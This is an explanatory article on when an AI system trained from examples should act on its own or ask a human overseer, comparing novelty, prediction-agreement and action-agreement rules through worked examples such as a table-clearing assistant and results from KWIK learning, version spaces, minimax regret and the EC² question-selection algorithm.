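# Asking Only When Plausible Hypotheses Disagree About What to Do

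## The rule and the two simpler rules it improves on

The action-agreement rule is a policy for deciding when an AI system that has learned from examples should act on its own and when it should first ask a person. It applies in situations unlike the examples, where several accounts of what people want may all fit everything the system has seen. The system acts if a single action would turn out well whichever account is true, and otherwise it asks. The rule belongs to AI safety research, which has reason to worry both about systems that do damage by guessing wrong and about systems that ask so many questions that they are hardly worth having.

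The *overseer* is the person or people the system can ask, and to *defer* is to hold off acting and ask the overseer. A *hypothesis* is a possible account of what people want or how the world works, and it gives a prediction or a recommended action for any input. A hypothesis is *data-consistent* if neither the training data nor the overseer's answers so far have ruled it out. A *novel input* is a situation unlike the training examples, and those examples may not determine the right way to handle it.

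### Why examples can leave a new case open

The usual illustration is a parable about tanks, told in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). In the parable, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It performed so well, on so little training data, that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

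It probably never happened, at least not like that. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, already called the story a "legend", and in their version the tanks are hidden behind trees and the network has to detect whether a tank is there. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects several decades of contradictory retellings, traces the story to a probable origin in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested after a talk on tank recognition that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right.

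This fault does occur in practice. The same essay quotes Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so they also differed from class to class. The classifier trained on these photographs was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that drive the output, revealed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects.

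In the fable, two hypotheses fit the labelled pictures perfectly. The label could depend on the tank or on the light. Both hypotheses predict the same label for every training photograph, so more photographs from the same two days could never tell them apart, and neither could a test on pictures held back from the same batch. A single picture of an American tank in sunshine would, but the training set has none.

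Better data collection would have prevented both that mishap and Dietterich's, but it cannot close every gap. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, describes a cat classifier trained only on house cats and dogs. People know from long experience that wild cats are cats, but nothing in that training set settles the question, even though nobody made a mistake in assembling it.

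The problem also arises when robots learn from demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or it may matter a good deal but they had too much else to attend to. The demonstrations look the same either way, and a robot that wrongly guesses the distance doesn't matter will carry hot coffee close to the laptop.

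Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already seen how general the difficulty was. They pointed out that even tens of thousands of correct answers don't fix the many adjustable parameters of a network, so two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. Later work supports this. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) reports that repeated training can produce many models with identical test performance but significantly different behaviour, even if only the random seed changes (the number that initializes the chance elements of training). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a similar result by D'Amour and colleagues, whose models did equally well on held-out data but diverged under stress tests. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the hypothesis its makers intended.

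### Asking "only when necessary"

Taylor and Yudkowsky wrote their 2016 proposal with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, all then at MIRI. They wanted a classifier that could recognise that a data set like the one in the parable contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask the user for clarification. They used the term *inductive ambiguity identification* for the problem of finding robust techniques that detect such ambiguity automatically and query the user "only when necessary".

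Many learning algorithms ask questions, but most do so to refine an idea they have already settled on. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article from a site of explainers on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical learner that identifies pictures of tanks by their brightness and asks questions to find exactly where the boundary lies. It shows the user random fields of pixels at middling light levels. The confused user marks them all as "not tanks", so the learner refines the wrong idea and concludes that only quite sunny pictures count. A person looking at the training photographs might have noticed that they fit more than one idea and asked which the user meant.

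The proposal is fairly clear about the kind of ambiguity to look for, but much less clear about what "necessary" means. In their opening list of research topics, Taylor and colleagues discuss data that leave the *classification* of a new case open. A few pages later, they describe systems that stop and consult a human operator if the data leave the correct "course of action" open. These two criteria are equivalent for a classifier that only prints labels, but they can differ once somebody uses the label. Suppose an officer only wants to know how many tanks are in a field. The sunlit American tank is still ambiguous, Soviet on one hypothesis and American on the other, but it adds one to the count either way, so asking about it would waste the officer's time.

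The phrase also leaves open how much disagreement is too much, and how bad a mistake must be to justify an interruption. The 2016 proposal sets a high bar, with guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, but applying that standard still requires deciding which mistakes are significant.

Guidance for commercial assistants has a similar gap. In the October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Looking at the sensitivity of actions improves on looking at labels, but the assistant still has to work out when a question is appropriate.

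### Three rules and two kinds of error

Any policy for asking can go wrong in two ways. It can produce a *needless question*, one whose possible answers would all lead to the same action. Or it can produce a *harmful act*, one the system takes without asking but the overseer would have stopped if asked.

Needless questions take time and delay the work. Merker and colleagues note that presenting a person with many candidate features, when only a few matter, adds to their mental load and degrades their feedback. A system that asks too much may therefore get worse answers to the questions that matter. The damage from harmful acts varies far more than the damage from needless questions. Some harmful acts are easy to undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) deals with those that cause serious medical errors, vehicle crashes and other irreparable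 harm.

The *novelty rule* is to defer on every input that is unlike the training data. It needs a measure of how much a new case differs from past ones, but no hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues study a related formal setup in which an agent can ask a mentor what to do. Their key assumption is that experience carries over between similar cases. If the agent handles a new case x by copying what the mentor would do in another case x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L‖x − x′‖ from what it would be with the mentor's own choice for x. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two cases and L is a fixed number. Copying is therefore safe when the cases are close enough, but it may be disastrous when they are far apart.

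Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking constantly or accept near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, the rate of questions and the agent's shortfall against the mentor can both go to zero over time. These results give reasonable support for caution about the unfamiliar, but the novelty rule doesn't account for cases that are far from anything in the training data and still have an obvious right answer.

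Under the *prediction-agreement rule*, the learner defers whenever the hypotheses consistent with the data make different predictions. Numerical predictions rarely match exactly, so the rule needs a tolerance. In MIRI's talk, an input counts as ambiguous if the hypotheses disagree about it by more than a small amount ε. Learners that can say "I don't know" work on this principle. This rule improves on the novelty rule because the learner no longer asks about an unfamiliar input if all the hypotheses consistent with the data agree on it.

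The *action-agreement rule* is to act when at least one action is acceptable under every hypothesis consistent with the data, and to defer otherwise. An action is *acceptable* under a hypothesis if, assuming the hypothesis is true, the action's result is within a stated tolerance of the best available result. The rule can therefore permit an action even when the hypotheses disagree greatly about the facts.

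Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a forerunner of this rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). Their simulated robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch without knowing whether its user minds a dirty carpet, moved boxes or opened doors. They write that asking about every such feature would be "unbearably tedious". Instead, the robot works out the best route for each combination of features it might be allowed to change, and a feature is worth asking about only if at least one of those routes would change it. In their example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and a door, and excludes a third box and another door because none of the best routes disturbs them.

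Rational choice theory also gives a more general reason to prefer a rule based on consequences. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of how people choose between acting and asking, uses the theory to predict that uncertainty should matter more when a mistake would be more serious. The novelty and prediction-agreement rules respond to unfamiliarity or disagreement, without accounting for how serious a mistake would be.

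### Clearing a table

Suppose an assistant is clearing a dining table. It has watched its owner throw away napkins and empty packets and keep keys and phones. Now it finds four things unlike anything it has seen: a paper crown, a jar with some sauce left in it, a pressed flower and a foreign coin. It can bin or keep each one. If it bins an item, the owner loses whatever that item is worth to them. Keeping any item carries a clutter penalty of 2.

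Three hypotheses about the owner fit everything the assistant has observed. The owner may be indifferent to odds and ends, or thrifty, or sentimental. The table gives each item's value to each possible owner.

| Item | Indifferent owner | Thrifty owner | Sentimental owner | Gap between highest and lowest | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper crown | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Bin, for any owner |
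| Jar with some sauce | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | Bin, for any owner |
| Pressed flower | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | Keep if sentimental, otherwise bin |
| Foreign coin | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | Keep, for any owner |

Under the novelty rule, the assistant asks about all four items because each is new to it. Under the prediction-agreement rule, with a tolerance of 0.1, it bins the crown and asks about the other three. Under the action-agreement rule, it asks only about the flower.

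The assistant doesn't need to ask about the jar or the coin. The hypotheses disagree about the jar's value, but it is 1 or less under all of them, and keeping the jar costs 2. They disagree even more about the coin, but its value is 3 or more under all of them, so the assistant would keep it even if the owner explained exactly what it was worth. The flower is worth asking about, because an assistant that never asked and went with the majority of its hypotheses would throw it away. If the owner is sentimental, that loses 200, whereas keeping the flower would have cost 2.

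Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 5 makes the assistant ask only about the flower, but the prediction-agreement rule can then miss a question that matters. Suppose there is also an old theatre ticket, worth 0 to the indifferent and thrifty owners and 5 to the sentimental one. The gap is 5, the same as for the coin, so the assistant doesn't ask. If it goes by the average value, about 1.7, it bins the ticket, which leaves a sentimental owner 3 worse off than if it had kept it. Not asking was safe for the coin because all its possible values are on the same side of 2, whereas the ticket's values fall on both sides. The assistant can't detect this difference from the size of the gap.

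The action-agreement rule also has a tolerance, and it asks one question at any setting below 2. At 2, keeping the flower becomes acceptable under every hypothesis, since the worst outcome is a bit of pointless clutter, so the assistant would keep it without asking. Whether even this one question is worth asking therefore depends on how the burden of asking compares with the value of information, which is the expected improvement from hearing an answer before acting.

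The example favors the rule because only one item in four is contentious, the assistant knows exactly how bad clutter is, and the true owner is among the three it considers. Both agreement rules depend heavily on this last assumption, called *realizability*. In less convenient cases, it is unclear how much more useful the rule is than refusing or asking about everything unfamiliar. That depends on how often plausible hypotheses differ about the facts but agree on what to do. It is also unclear how a system can know which disagreements matter, since it must judge the consequences with the same incomplete knowledge that made it uncertain.

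## Comparing the predictions of hypotheses that fit the data

In the example of the dining table, the assistant started with three ready-made hypotheses about its owner. A real system has to build its own set, and how it does so largely determines how often it asks. If the set is too small, it may leave out the true hypothesis. But each added hypothesis can disagree with the others, so a system with a very large set may ask about almost everything.

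### Which hypotheses to keep

The strictest test, exact consistency, keeps only the hypotheses that reproduce every label, a set learning theorists call the *version space*. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) builds this set explicitly. Its learner has to find a rule about the order of events, for example that a delivery robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The user knows the rule but can't write it in formal logic. The learner generates every formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million in the experiments, and discards those that conflict with the user's labels. It then finds a sequence of events on which its current best guess and a rival formula disagree, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. In one run, the best guess allowed two pickups in a row before a delivery. The user rejected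 that sequence, which eliminated the guess.

This works badly if labels can be wrong or if people behave differently from day to day, because a single odd example permanently eliminates the true hypothesis. Roy and Huang avoided this by using a simulated teacher who never errs. A looser test keeps every model whose error rate is within some margin of a good reference model's, and researchers call the models it keeps a *Rashomon set*. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right margin depends on the application.

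Another option is to give each hypothesis a probability, update the probabilities as evidence comes in, and keep only the most probable hypotheses. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) take hypotheses in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. Suppose five hypotheses have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. If β is 0.9, this method keeps the first three.

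*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses a different cutoff for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. A hypothesis stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. With α at 0.03, the fourth hypothesis in the example also stays, because 0.04 is more than 0.03 × 0.99, but the fifth is dropped.

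With this cutoff, if the correct hypothesis starts with probability w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million, an α of one in a hundred million makes that probability at least 99%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any retained hypothesis gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the minimums are 0.4 and 0.3, so the imitator asks 30% of the time. A smaller α strengthens the guarantee, but it also keeps more hypotheses, which lowers the minimums and makes the imitator ask more often.

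Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the imitator asks, but the limit grows with the cube of 1/α and is far too large to be useful in their own toy simulation. The imitator in that simulation stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it started with about half a million hypotheses about her choices. It asked far less than the limit allows, about 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

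None of these methods applies directly to large neural networks. Listing every nearly optimal model is generally intractable, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, so in practice developers approximate the full set with an ensemble of trained models. They can retrain a network several times, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of one trained network to produce many variants. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends dropout because it takes much less computation than retraining.

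However, the members of an ensemble tend to resemble each other. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. Networks tend to learn simple functions, so the members may all classify by background and confidently label a cow in the desert as a camel. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues give one network several output heads and train them to label the training images correctly while making their predictions on new, unlabelled images as statistically independent as possible. Training the heads to give opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature.

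In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. However, it needs unlabelled examples from the new setting in advance, which a system won't have when it meets something unexpected. Agreement among ensemble members is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement across a complete version space.

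### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned the comparison of predictions into a game with strict rules, usually shortened to KWIK. It goes as follows:

1. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from a class H that the learner knows.
2. In each round, the adversary presents an input, which can be as awkward as it likes.
3. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
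4. A prediction must be within ε of the true output, and one larger error loses the whole game. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the true output, possibly with some noise.

In KWIK, the learner may fail with probability at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit. Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK as a precedent for their zero-mistakes standard.

The adversary makes the game hard, but including one is justified because most guarantees in machine learning assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and using a system can itself make that assumption false. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets hearing about the tank classifier and disguising their tanks as American ones. A KWIK guarantee would still hold, since it makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Like all the guarantees in this section, it does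 assume realizability.

If H is finite and the answers have no noise, a simple method, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm, wins the game. The learner keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit the answers so far. If they all predict the same output for a new input, the learner gives that output, which must be right because the true hypothesis is on the list. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", observes the true output and crosses off every hypothesis that predicted something else.

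Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is there, and another is a peacemaker, whose presence prevents it. The learner has to predict which groups will fight. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Carl, there are six possible pairings of instigator and peacemaker. If all three turn up, the learner can predict that there will be no fight, even though it has never seen this group, because the peacemaker must be among them. If Ann and Bob come without Carl, the hypotheses disagree and the learner outputs "I don't know". A fight breaks out, so Carl must be the peacemaker. The learner still can't tell whether Ann or Bob is the instigator, but either way it can predict that no group that includes Carl will fight.

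The learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. It answers "I don't know" only if at least two hypotheses on the list disagree, and the true output can match only one of their predictions, so every such answer removes at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never removed, so this can happen at most |H| − 1 times. With ten patrons there are 90 pairings, so the learner needs at most 89 questions, whereas memorizing the result for every possible group could take 1,024.

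Noise increases the number of times a method must answer "I don't know", because a single observation can no longer rule out a hypothesis. Li and colleagues' method has to give that answer 185 times just to estimate the bias of one coin to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The limit of |H| − 1 questions is high if H is enormous, and sometimes the learner needs that many. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider a learner that has to find the one "yes" among all strings of n binary digits. Until it sees the "yes", the remaining hypotheses disagree about every string it hasn't met, so it may have to ask 2ⁿ − 1 times. A learner that guesses "no" each time makes just one mistake.

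Something similar happens with conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose a robot has to learn which of n possible conditions must hold before it may enter a room. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes guesses "false" whenever it is unsure and makes at most n + 1 mistakes. For 40 conditions, that is about a million "I don't know" answers compared with at most 41 mistakes.

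A robot that guesses "false" errs only by staying out of rooms it could have entered. If it loses almost nothing by staying out, then staying out is acceptable under every hypothesis, and the robot has no reason to ask a million questions about whether it could have gone in.

Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner allowed to make even one mistake can ask far fewer questions. With a million hypotheses, a learner that must never be wrong may need to ask 999,999. If it can be wrong once, it can predict what most of its hypotheses predict whenever fewer than a thousand disagree. If that prediction turns out to be wrong, only the hypotheses that disagreed remain, and the learner needs fewer than a thousand further questions. If a thousand or more disagree, it asks, and either answer eliminates at least a thousand hypotheses. A refined version of this method needs about √(2|H|) questions, where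 |H| is the number of hypotheses, or roughly 1,400 in this example. But this allowance treats all mistakes alike, and a single mistake could be a catastrophe for a system that acts in the world. It would be much safer to allow only wrong predictions that don't affect what the system does.

A learner that can choose its own questions usually does far better than these worst-case figures, because a well-chosen question can eliminate a large share of the candidates at once. Roy and Huang prove the same kind of limit, one less than the number of truly different formulas, but in their experiments the learner needed only 6.2 questions on average beyond an initial ten labelled examples, and about 11 for the largest rules. A deployed system has less freedom to choose its questions, since it has to deal with situations as they come.

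### Checking an infinite set with two of its members

The enumeration algorithm has to store every hypothesis on its list, which can take an exponential amount of memory (Balsubramani, 2015, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*). Some infinite classes can be handled without storing every hypothesis. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) shows how to do this for systems that translate questions into database queries. The system answers only if every mapping consistent with the training data gives the same translation, and otherwise returns "don't know".

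A mapping here is a table of how many times each word contributes each database term. The training examples pair whole phrases with their translations but don't show which word produced which term. Often, a new phrase can be translated without that information. Suppose the examples include "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". Subtracting the second phrase from the first and adding the third leaves the words "area of Ohio". The same arithmetic on the translations leaves the terms for "area" and "Ohio". Every mapping that fits the examples must give this result, however it assigns terms to individual words.

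To test for unanimity in general, the system needs to compare only two mappings, provided it picks them in the right way. The argument is geometric:

- Each mapping is a list of numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space of many dimensions. The training examples impose linear constraints, so the consistent mappings form a convex region with flat sides.
- Take a first mapping, M₁, from the interior of the region, and an input on which some consistent mappings disagree. The mappings that give this input the same output as M₁ all lie on a slice through the region with at least one dimension fewer than the region itself.
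- Draw a second mapping, M₂, at random from a small ball around M₁ that has the region's full dimension. The probability that M₂ falls exactly on the slice is zero, just as a dart has no chance of hitting an infinitely thin line.

If M₁ and M₂ give the same output, then with probability 1 so does every other consistent mapping. The system finds the two mappings once, during training, and after that each new question takes only two quick calculations. The method ignores the requirement that the entries be whole numbers. Ignoring this requirement enlarges the set of mappings, so the system may abstain more often, but doing so can't introduce errors. Agreement between two neural networks trained from different random seeds doesn't guarantee that other networks that fit the data well would also agree.

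Khani and colleagues tested a still looser version of their approach on GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. This version answers a question only if, like the one about Ohio, it is a sum or difference of training examples. Every answer the system gave was correct (100% precision). It recovered the right database terms for 70% of the test questions and the full query, with the terms in the right structure, for 59%. The best conventional system at the time reached 91.1% on both precision and recall, so it answered far more questions but got some wrong.

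The perfect precision is more impressive because the theory doesn't strictly apply. It assumes that a word always contributes the same terms, but "largest" means something different for a river than for a city. Khani and colleagues reduced this problem by using pairs of words, but they acknowledge that their assumptions are still false for real language. The test was fairly small, and even with no errors in about 165 full queries, the true error rate could be nearly 2%.

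A learner that must never be wrong can safely predict only when all the hypotheses consistent with the data agree, because if they disagree about an input, at least two outputs are still possible. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) likewise calls it optimal to predict only when all the classifiers in the version space agree. But unanimous prediction is optimal only for giving correct outputs, and a learner can often choose an action without knowing the correct output.

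### Disagreements that don't affect the choice

Some hypotheses disagree only about events that can't happen. In one of Roy and Huang's test environments, a simulated taxi, one formula requires the passenger to be delivered eventually and another requires a pickup followed by a delivery. The formulas are logically different, but the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so the learner treats them as equivalent and doesn't ask about the difference. When the learner considered only sequences of events that could occur, it needed an average of just 2.5 questions beyond the initial examples across the test environments.

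Other disagreements make no difference to the best choice, as with the jar and the coin on the dining table. The example Li and colleagues use to introduce KWIK shows this, though they use it to make a different point. An agent travels repeatedly from one side of a small map to the other and wants to take the lowest-cost of three paths. Each edge has a label of three binary digits, and its cost is the sum of the hidden weights that those digits select. If the weights are a, b and c, an edge labelled [0,1,1] costs b + c. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent starts out knowing only the map and its labels, and learns an edge's cost by crossing it.

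On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It crosses four edges labelled [1,1,1], which cost 3 each, and one labelled [1,0,0], which costs 1. It now knows that a is 1 and b + c is 2, but not the separate values of b and c. All three paths include the four edges that cost 3, so their total costs are as follows.

| Path | Other edges | Cost, as far as the agent can tell |
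|---|---|---|
| Top | [0,0,1] and [0,0,1] | 12 + 2c |
| Middle | [1,0,0] | 13 |
| Bottom | [0,1,1] and [0,0,0] | 14 |

(Li and colleagues print 15 for the bottom path in one place and 14 in another. The sum is 14.)

An agent that fits a single set of weights to this data might well choose 1, 1 and 1. It would then estimate the top path's total at 14 and forever take the middle path, which has a total 1 higher than necessary. A KWIK learner detects that the data don't determine c. Li and colleagues have it provisionally set c to zero, so it tries the top path and finds that the total is only 12.

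The unknown was worth resolving here only because c could have been below 0.5, the point at which the top and middle paths cost the same. Suppose the agent had already known that any edge labelled [0,0,1] costs at least 1. The top path would then cost between 14 and 16. A KWIK learner with a tolerance of 0.1 would still have to answer "I don't know" if asked for the exact cost, but the middle path would be cheapest anywhere in that range. If instead c were certain to be below 0.4, the agent could take the top path without asking, again without knowing its exact cost.

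How much the hypotheses disagree therefore depends on what we compare. After the first trip, they disagree about two of the three weights but about the cost of only one path. The value c = 0.5 divides them into two decision regions, one where the top path is best and one where the middle path is. The hypotheses disagree about the best path only if both regions still contain plausible hypotheses, and only then can learning c change the agent's choice.

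## Testing whether one action is acceptable under every hypothesis

The action-agreement rule needs a test that a computer can run. Let U(a, h) be the value of the result if the system takes action a and hypothesis h is true. The *regret* of a under h is the difference between U(a, h) and the value of the best action under h. At a tolerance of ε, each hypothesis has its own set of acceptable actions:

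A_ε(h) = {a : the regret of a under h is at most ε}

The system acts if at least one action belongs to A_ε(h) for every data-consistent h. Otherwise it asks.

These are the regrets for the pressed flower on the dining table.

| Action | Indifferent owner | Thrifty owner | Sentimental owner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 0 | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| Keep | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At ε = 0, the acceptable sets are {bin}, {bin} and {keep}. No action is in all three, so the assistant has to ask. At ε = 2, the sets are {bin, keep}, {bin, keep} and {keep}, so the assistant can keep the flower without asking. Binning it would pass the test only if ε were at least 198.

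The system needs only the last column. It finds the action whose largest regret is smallest, known in decision theory as the *minimax regret* action, and takes it if that regret is at most ε. In each situation, that regret is therefore the lowest tolerance at which the system acts without asking.

Regret compares an action only with the available alternatives, so every hypothesis has at least one acceptable action, however bad the options are. An assistant that could only throw the flower away or burn it would pass the test at ε = 0, because a sentimental owner would lose just as much either way. The test protects the owner only if the possible actions include a harmless one, such as leaving the flower on the table.

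### Why comparing hypotheses in pairs is not enough

Khani and colleagues could check whether infinitely many mappings agreed by comparing just two of them. This shortcut relies on equality being transitive, so two outputs that both equal a third also equal each other. It doesn't extend to acceptable actions, because two hypotheses can each share an acceptable action with a third but have none in common with each other.

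Suppose a guest is allergic to nuts, milk or wheat, but the host doesn't know which. There are three cakes. The almond cake contains nuts, the cheesecake contains milk and the sponge contains wheat, and none contains either of the other two allergens. The acceptable sets are:

- if the allergy is to nuts, {cheesecake, sponge}
- if it is to milk, {almond cake, sponge}
- if it is to wheat, {almond cake, cheesecake}

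Any two of these sets have a cake in common, but no cake is in all three. A system that compared the hypotheses two at a time would always find a cake that is safe under both, but any cake it served could still make the guest ill.

Comparing hypotheses three at a time would fail in the same way with four cakes and four allergies, if each allergy rules out a different cake. With m actions, the system may have to check groups of m hypotheses, but never larger ones. If no action is acceptable under every hypothesis, then for each action we can pick a hypothesis under which it is unacceptable. This gives a group of at most m hypotheses with no acceptable action in common.

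The system can check the actions one by one, looking for a hypothesis under which each is unacceptable, instead of searching through groups. With 50 actions and 2,000 hypotheses, that takes at most 100,000 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. The test is easy to run once the system has its hypotheses and can work out the consequences of each action, but deciding what to ask when the test fails is much harder.

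### Choosing questions when each hypothesis has one right action

An obvious strategy is to ask the question that eliminates the most hypotheses, weighted by their probability. This is called *generalized binary search* because the ideal yes-or-no question splits the hypotheses in half. It works well when the aim is to identify the true hypothesis, since the average number of questions is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

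Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, showed that halving can do very badly when the aim is only to choose an action. They considered hypotheses that fall into separate classes, one for each action, so the decision regions don't overlap. The learner needs to find the right class but not the right hypothesis within it.

Here is their counterexample in the form of a dinner. A guest can't eat one particular ingredient out of 1,000, each equally likely to be the one, and the cook can ask about one ingredient at a time. The planned dish contains saffron and none of the other 999. The cook should ask about saffron, because that one answer decides whether to serve the dish. But halving gives saffron no priority, because a question about any ingredient eliminates the same expected share of the hypotheses. The cook may work through the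 list and ask roughly 500 questions on average.

Golovin and colleagues' remedy is to draw an edge between every two hypotheses with different best actions. Each edge's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the hypotheses it connects. Their algorithm, EC², asks whichever question is expected to cut the most weight and stops when no edges are left.

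The dinner example has 999 edges, all connected to the saffron hypothesis. Asking about saffron cuts all of them, whatever the answer. If EC² asks about any other ingredient, the guest can almost certainly eat it, and that answer cuts only one edge. The rare opposite answer cuts all 999, so the average is about two. EC² therefore asks about saffron first. The average number of questions it asks is never more than 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, or about 15 times with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses.

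Making halving aware of the classes isn't enough. A system could ask the question that most reduces its uncertainty about the right class, or the one that would most improve its decision if it acted right after the answer. Both criteria look only one question ahead, so they undervalue questions that help only in combination. Suppose two switches control a light, which is on when their positions differ. If all positions are equally likely, learning one switch's position reveals nothing about the light, but learning both shows whether it is on. Golovin and colleagues construct cases with n hypotheses in which each of these criteria requires on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimum. EC² does better because it counts the progress made by the first question. The two switches have four possible combinations, with four edges between those that leave the light on and those that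 leave it off, and the first question cuts three of these edges.

Unreliable answers make the goal harder to define. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some edges may remain even after the learner has asked every possible question. Golovin and colleagues therefore let the learner stop once it is sure that asking the remaining questions would not change its decision. They tested a faster approximation of EC² on simulated people who gave noisy answers, to identify which of four economic theories described each person's choices between lotteries. The approximation did best when the theories had fixed parameters, and both halving and the one-step improvement criterion did worse than choosing questions at random. When the parameters were also uncertain, ordinary information gain did best by a small margin.

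### When several actions would do

EC² assumes that each hypothesis belongs to exactly one region. This is often false when the tolerance is more than negligible. In the cake example, a guest with a nut allergy can safely eat two of the cakes, so the nut-allergy hypothesis belongs to two regions.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, allow regions to overlap and call the resulting problem *decision region determination*. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and a list of possible questions, and every hypothesis predicts a definite answer to every question. The learner stops as soon as all the remaining hypotheses lie inside one region. This is the action-agreement test, because each region contains the hypotheses under which a particular action is acceptable. The aim is to pass the test with the fewest questions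 on average.

Edges between pairs no longer work. Any two allergies have a safe cake in common, so there would be no edges to cut and the learner would stop before asking anything. Javdani and colleagues instead use *hyperedges*, which can join more than two things:

1. They merge hypotheses that belong to exactly the same regions into a single subregion.
2. They draw a hyperedge around every group of k subregions that doesn't fit inside one region. The same subregion may appear in a group more than once.
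3. They give each hyperedge a weight equal to the product of its members' probabilities.
4. The learner asks whichever question should remove the most weight, and repeats this until none is left.

If k is large enough, the weight reaches zero exactly when all the remaining hypotheses fit in one region. Javdani and colleagues find a safe value of k by counting the most regions that any hypothesis belongs to and the most subregions that any region contains, then adding one to the smaller number. For the cakes, both numbers are 2, so k is 3, and the only hyperedge joins all three allergies. Asking whether the guest is allergic to nuts removes this hyperedge whatever the answer. If the guest says yes, the cheesecake and the sponge are safe; otherwise, the almond cake is. One question is always enough to find a safe cake, whereas finding out the exact allergy would take a second question two times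 out of three.

Choosing questions by looking only one step ahead works fairly well with this measure, because a question never becomes more useful as answers to other questions come in. Javdani and colleagues use these diminishing returns to prove that the average number of questions is at most (k ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the optimum. If the regions don't overlap, k is 2 and the limit is the same as for EC². *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) later improved the limit to the order of log m + min(d, r log d), where m is the number of hypotheses, d is the number in the largest region and r is the most regions that any hypothesis belongs to. In this limit, the overlap between regions no longer multiplies log m.

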